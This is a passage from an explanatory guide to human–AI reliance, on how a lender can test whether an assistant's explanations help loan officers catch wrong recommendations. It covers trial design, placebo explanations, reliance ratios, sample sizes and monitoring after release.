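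An experiment with explanations that revealed possible gender bias fits this account. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted words about gender instead of words relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others, and the researcher Maria De-Arteaga says the explanations did not lead to fairer decisions either. Participants could see that the AI had used words about gender, but they could not tell from this whether its answer was wrong in that case.

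If an AI marks people down for their gender, someone should object even when its answer happens to be accurate. But a loan officer who overrides individual cases is badly placed to do so. The lender needs to correct the model, so the explanation has to reach the people who maintain it.

An explanation does help people when it exposes an error. In the experiment with the AI called Theta, participants followed fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. If an AI wrote more consistent explanations, people would lose even that clue that an answer was wrong.

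### The explanation may look like competence

The remaining account is that a system that gives reasons seems knowledgeable, because people who can give reasons usually know the subject. In the screening experiment, Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Wright reports that the later version of the paper links this to the illusion of explanatory depth described earlier.

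Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a judgement, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's judgement, as calculated with SHAP. The researchers altered some of the input data so that half of the AI's judgements were wrong. They told participants nothing about how accurate their own answers were.

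Over twelve cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The AI's advice therefore made their answers slightly less accurate overall. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who felt they understood the AI's reasoning also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. People who held either of these attitudes more strongly tended to switch to wrong answers more often. Among people with the same attitudes, however, those who felt they understood the AI better made fewer such switches.

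Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people notice a bad recommendation, but can also make them trust the AI more and feel less responsible for checking it. Feeling less responsible matters because an officer who thinks of a refusal as the assistant's decision has less reason to open the file.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who felt they understood or trusted the AI, so the links between those attitudes and people's choices are only correlations. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was just 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200.

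The paper also stresses that explanations led people towards wrong answers but not right ones. Yet the overall association between people feeling they understood the AI and switching was almost identical for right answers (0.174) and wrong answers (0.173). The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that explanations themselves do harm than that people follow an AI more often when they feel they understand it. The task was also unusual because the AI was wrong half the time, and few organisations would keep such an AI.

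### Making people decide first

If people accept recommendations without thinking, the lender can change the order in which they see things. Buçinca and colleagues call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong, and tested three designs:

- The person decides first, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the decision.
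- The person has to wait before the suggestion appears.
- The person sees the suggestion only after asking for it.

Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations with the suggestions, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a lender that chose its software by asking officers which version they liked might choose a less effective one. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so these designs may do little for officers who are less inclined to think hard and most need the help.

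Having users decide first does not fully solve the problem either. The participants who priced cars all made their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and they still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues nevertheless recommend that users record an independent judgement first. They also suggest telling users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change of mind, but they did not test these measures.

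A more radical proposal is to stop giving recommendations. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller observes that when an AI gives a recommendation without an explanation, experts tend to rely on their own expertise and novices tend to rely too much on the tool. He proposes that the AI instead help people test their own hypotheses by presenting the evidence for and against each option. The loan officer would see what counts in favour of approval, such as a steady salary, as well as the overdrafts. This does not solve the problem of verification, because the officer still can't tell from the file how much each fact should count.

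For a lender, a reasonable procedure would combine these ideas:

1. The officer sees the application and the bank statements, without the assistant's recommendation.
2. The officer records a provisional decision and the main reason for it.
3. The screen then shows the recommendation, the tested reasons for it, and the entries in the file that support or contradict them.
4. If the officer changes the decision, they record which fact changed their mind.

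This takes longer, so a lender might reserve it for borderline files and a random sample of the rest. An officer who has committed to an answer may also defend it against a better recommendation. The lender could at least tell from the written reasons whether an officer who changed a decision pointed to a fact in the file or cited only the assistant's disagreement.

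## Testing an explanation on its users

A lender can't predict from published experiments whether its own explanation will help, because the effect of explanations varies from task to task and is close to zero on average. It has to test the explanation on its own officers and files before release. The test should measure separately how often officers accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, since an explanation can raise overall accuracy while officers catch fewer of the system's mistakes.

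The lender should first check that the explanation is faithful, which a trial on users can't establish.

### How to run the trial

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. A lender can use the same order:

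1. Collect closed applications, remove the names, and have two experienced officers agree on the right decision for each without seeing the assistant's recommendation.
2. Include applications that the assistant got wrong in earlier tests.
3. Randomly assign the other officers to different versions of the explanation.
4. Show each officer a file without the recommendation, and record their decision.
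5. Show the recommendation, with the explanation for that officer's version.
6. Record the final decision, how long it took and which documents the officer opened.
7. Ask about trust and satisfaction at the end, so that the questions don't influence the decisions.

Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the "right" decision here is the one the lender's policy requires given the correct facts.

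The mistakes should be real, such as a misread bank statement, and the assistant should explain them in its usual way. If staff invented obvious mistakes, officers would catch a larger share of mistakes in the trial than they do at work.

Recording a first decision may make officers more careful, so if the finished product will show its recommendation immediately, the lender should add a group that sees it from the start.

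### Four versions to compare

| Version | What the officer sees with the recommendation to refuse |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing else |
| Source passage | "Applicants must have stable income." |
| Full explanation | "The account was overdrawn in five of the last six months. With two overdrawn months or fewer, the assistant would have recommended approval." The bank statements appear alongside. |
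| Empty explanation | "The assistant considered the details of this application together with the lending policy. It recommended refusal because this analysis did not support approval." |

The empty explanation is a placebo that looks like a reason but contains no information about the file. If officers do equally well with the full and the empty versions, the content of the full explanation isn't helping them.

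The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the job was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested real and empty explanations in a nutrition app that recommended salad for someone who disliked it. Four of the ten participants given a real explanation chose the salad, as did four of the ten given an empty one. None of the ten given no explanation chose it. Groups of ten are too small to settle whether empty explanations influence people, and the effect can go the other way. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs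 had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. The lender therefore has to measure the effect on its own officers. It should use empty explanations only on closed files and tell participants about them afterwards.

Testing explanations on language models costs little, but it measures how the models respond, so it can't replace testing them on the officers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models as judges in a comparison of this kind. They were right in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with an empty one, and the differences could be due to chance.

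### A worked trial

In an invented example, officers make 100 yes-or-no decisions with the recommendation alone and 100 with the full explanation. The recommendation is right in 80 of each 100.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Agreement with the assistant | 78 | 91 |
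| Correct decisions | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 5 = 81 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 5 |
| Total cost | (5 × 10) + 12 = 62 | (5 × 15) + 4 = 79 |

The last row is based on the assumption that following wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Accuracy has improved, but officers catch half as many errors and the total harm is greater.

With the explanation, users reject right advice eight fewer times and accept wrong advice five more times. This raises the total cost if accepting wrong advice costs more than 1.6 times as much as rejecting right advice (8 ÷ 5). The lender should decide how the two costs compare before it sees the results, and may need different ratios for wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

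Real trials have produced similar patterns. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance largely when the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so the higher score doesn't show that they got better at recognising bad advice.

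As in the Theta experiment, whether the explanation improves accuracy also depends on how often the advice is right. If half the advice were wrong and officers' acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 67.5% without explanations and 60% with them. At these rates, the explanation improves accuracy only if the advice is right more than about 71% of the time. A lender that adds errors to its test should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately, then recalculate accuracy and cost using the system's real error rate.

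### Who was right before seeing the advice

An officer who accepts wrong advice may have abandoned a correct decision, or may have made the same mistake already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these cases with two ratios, which is why the trial has to record a first decision:

relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice / times the user was first wrong and the advice was right

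relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right decision / times the user was first right and the advice was wrong

Suppose officers in each version of the worked trial first decided 72 of the 100 cases correctly. They were wrong in 20 of the 80 cases where the advice was right, and right in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong.

| Ratio | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
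| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

Officers changed seven correct decisions to follow wrong advice when they had the explanation, compared with two when they didn't. In each version, they also accepted wrong advice eight times when it matched a mistake they had already made.

The lender needs both ratios because one can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than those that only showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

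Schemmer and colleagues got a better result when 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a barely significant increase. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a drop that could easily be chance. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose each person's 16 reviews so that half came with wrong advice. They also balanced the two kinds of mistake, as a lender could do with wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

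Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the worked trial, the version with explanations meets this standard, with 81 correct decisions against 80 for the assistant alone and 72 for the officers alone. The version without explanations falls short, with 78. Because the standard treats all mistakes as equally bad, it would lead the lender to choose the costlier version. The researchers accept that other tasks may need other standards.

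### Why agreement and stated trust mislead

A vendor could present the rise in agreement from 78 to 91 as proof that officers value the explanations. But agreement includes wrong advice that officers accepted. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three ways in which researchers define excessive acceptance:

- People accept advice more often than the system is right.
- They accept wrong advice more often than right advice.
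- They give up right decisions for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong decisions for right advice.

Only the first definition would flag the explained version, because 91 is more than 80. Even that check can miss a serious problem. An officer who accepted 60 of the 80 right recommendations and all 20 wrong ones would agree with the assistant exactly 80 times without catching any of its errors.

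Stated trust is a weak guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its advice more, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. In the hotel review experiment, people with explanations switched to correct advice more often, but their average trust was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for people without explanations, so a survey of trust would not have shown the improvement.

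### What a satisfaction scale can show

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as how far users "feel that they understand" the system. On its satisfaction scale, users rate how much they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." Other statements cover whether the explanation seems complete, is useful for the user's goals, and helps them judge when to trust the system.

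The evidence for the scale is thin. The researchers asked 35 practitioners whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. They then had eight volunteers use it to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that, with so few people, was not quite statistically significant. This suggests that the scale can detect a clumsy explanation, but it doesn't show that people would give a low score to a well-written false one.

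Adding more rating questions may not help much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations that scored well for satisfaction also tended to score well for completeness, consistency and trust, so people may be answering each question from the same general impression.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared users' ratings with their performance. In the study, 189 people learned the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. One group got real explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. Another got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". A third got none. In a test afterwards, answers were off by an average of 2.52 years with real explanations, 3.05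 with empty ones and 2.87 with none.

People did clearly better in the test with real explanations than with empty ones, but they were equally satisfied with the AI whichever kind it gave. The researchers could not establish that two other ratings were equal, including how much the explanations had helped. People who did better in the test tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, so ratings may partly reflect how well people think they did.

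A lender can still use the scale to learn whether officers find an explanation confusing or too long, but should not use it to choose between versions that lead to different decisions.

### Testing the letter on applicants

Applicants have no recommendation to accept or reject, so the lender should test what they understand. It can give volunteers an invented application and a refusal letter, using the policy sentence for some, the full notice for others and an empty letter for the rest. For the notice in the previous section, the test could be:

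| Can the person… | Task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| name the main reason? | Say in your own words why the lender refused. | The overdrafts |
| predict what would change the result? | Would the lender have approved the loan with a year in the job and the same overdrafts? With three overdrawn months and the same job? With one? | No, no, yes |
| spot a wrong input? | Compare the letter with bank statements that show only two overdrawn months. | The letter gives the wrong number of months |

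The answer to the question about a year in the job is in the letter, so a right answer may show only that the person read it. The question about three overdrawn months is a better test because the person has to work out the answer. The lender should take the right answers from the scoring model, not the letter. If people apply the letter correctly but their answers differ from the model's, the letter is wrong.

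Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. Confident wrong predictions matter most, since an applicant might act on them. Hoffman and colleagues also describe a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for faults that researchers have planted in an explanation. The wrong-input test adapts this task. Some participants should get bank statements that match the letter, because otherwise someone who reports an error every time would get a perfect score.

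These researchers advise using more than one kind of test, since people can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an applicant may be able to repeat the main reason for a decision but not know what to do about it.

### How many cases, and whose decisions

The number of wrong recommendations limits what a trial can detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs roughly this many decisions on wrong advice:

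n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which officers accept wrong advice in the two versions.

| Change to detect | Decisions on wrong advice, per version | Total per version if 2% of advice is wrong | Total per version if half is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 55 | 2,750 | 110 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 19,250 | 770 |

When errors are rare, adding extra ones is the only practical way to test whether officers catch them. But officers who see many errors may become suspicious and check more than they would at work. Testing a second, smaller group on files with the usual error rate could show whether this happens.

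The formula assumes that decisions are independent. But an officer who accepts one piece of wrong advice is likely to accept others, so the lender can learn little about its other officers from 55 decisions by one. If each officer decides ten cases with wrong advice and those decisions are slightly correlated (0.1), the lender needs 1.9 times as many decisions. That means about 11 officers per version for the larger change and 74 for the smaller one. A lender with fewer officers can have each of them use every version on different files, but it will detect only large effects.

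Practice also complicates the results, because officers may learn to use an explanation or stop reading it once it becomes familiar. The lender should give everyone a few practice files, vary the order of the rest, and compare early decisions with late ones. Berger and colleagues found that only three of the ten studies that gave people feedback examined how their use of the AI changed over time. The others reported averages, which can hide both learning and growing carelessness.

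Most published trials tested the wrong people for this purpose. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or paid online volunteers. Loan officers, by contrast, know the policy, have targets to meet, and may have to answer for a bad decision. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid volunteers on tutoring decisions and found no significant difference in overreliance when both groups saw written reasoning alone. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one profession and one kind of explanation. A lender can use volunteers to find confusing wording. Volunteers are also reasonable stand-ins for applicants, although they haven't just been refused a loan. The main trial needs loan officers working under their normal time limits.

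### What to change when a version fails

| Result | What to change |
|---|---|
| Officers accept more right advice and more wrong advice | Show the evidence for and against the recommendation, and have officers decide first |
| The full explanation does no better than the empty one | Replace general statements with facts that officers can check in the file |
| Officers reject too much right advice | Find out which facts they doubt, and show how often similar recommendations were right |
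| Officers miss one particular kind of error | Correct the system, or send those cases to a second officer |
| Officers decide well but dislike the explanation | Make it quicker to use without removing what helped |
| Applicants name the wrong reason | Put the main reason first and cut minor ones |
| Applicants can't predict what would change the result | Add a change that the lender has tested |
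| Applicants miss a wrong input | Print each fact beside its date and source |

Measures that helped in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed include second opinions and designs that make people think first. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect, nor did several kinds of explanation. For officers who reject correct advice, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce such rejections without an equal rise in overreliance.

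Adding explanation can make overreliance worse. Experiments in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) suggest that people can get an illusion of understanding even from interfaces that let them question an AI about its advice. The lender should change one thing at a time and repeat the trial with new files, since officers may remember the old ones.

### After release

The lender can keep testing officers by mixing closed files with known errors into their work, as suggested earlier for auditors. It needs a safeguard to keep decisions on these files from reaching real applicants. The lender should tell officers that it tests them this way and show them the right answer after each test file, which also gives them the feedback that most experiments left out.

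Suppose officers caught half the errors in the trial, and the lender now adds 20 such files a month. If their performance hadn't changed, they would catch five or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a result that low is a good reason to investigate. A perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers who caught 30 errors out of 30 could still be missing up to about 10% in the long run.

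Test files contain only errors that the lender already knows about. To find new ones, the lender should have a second officer decide a random sample of live applications without seeing the recommendation, and investigate every disagreement. It can also find new errors through applicants' corrections. If several people report the same wrong input, the lender should add that error to its test files and check whether officers catch it.

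The lender should repeat the trial whenever the vendor changes the model or anyone rewrites the explanations. Even a more accurate model needs a new trial, because officers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.
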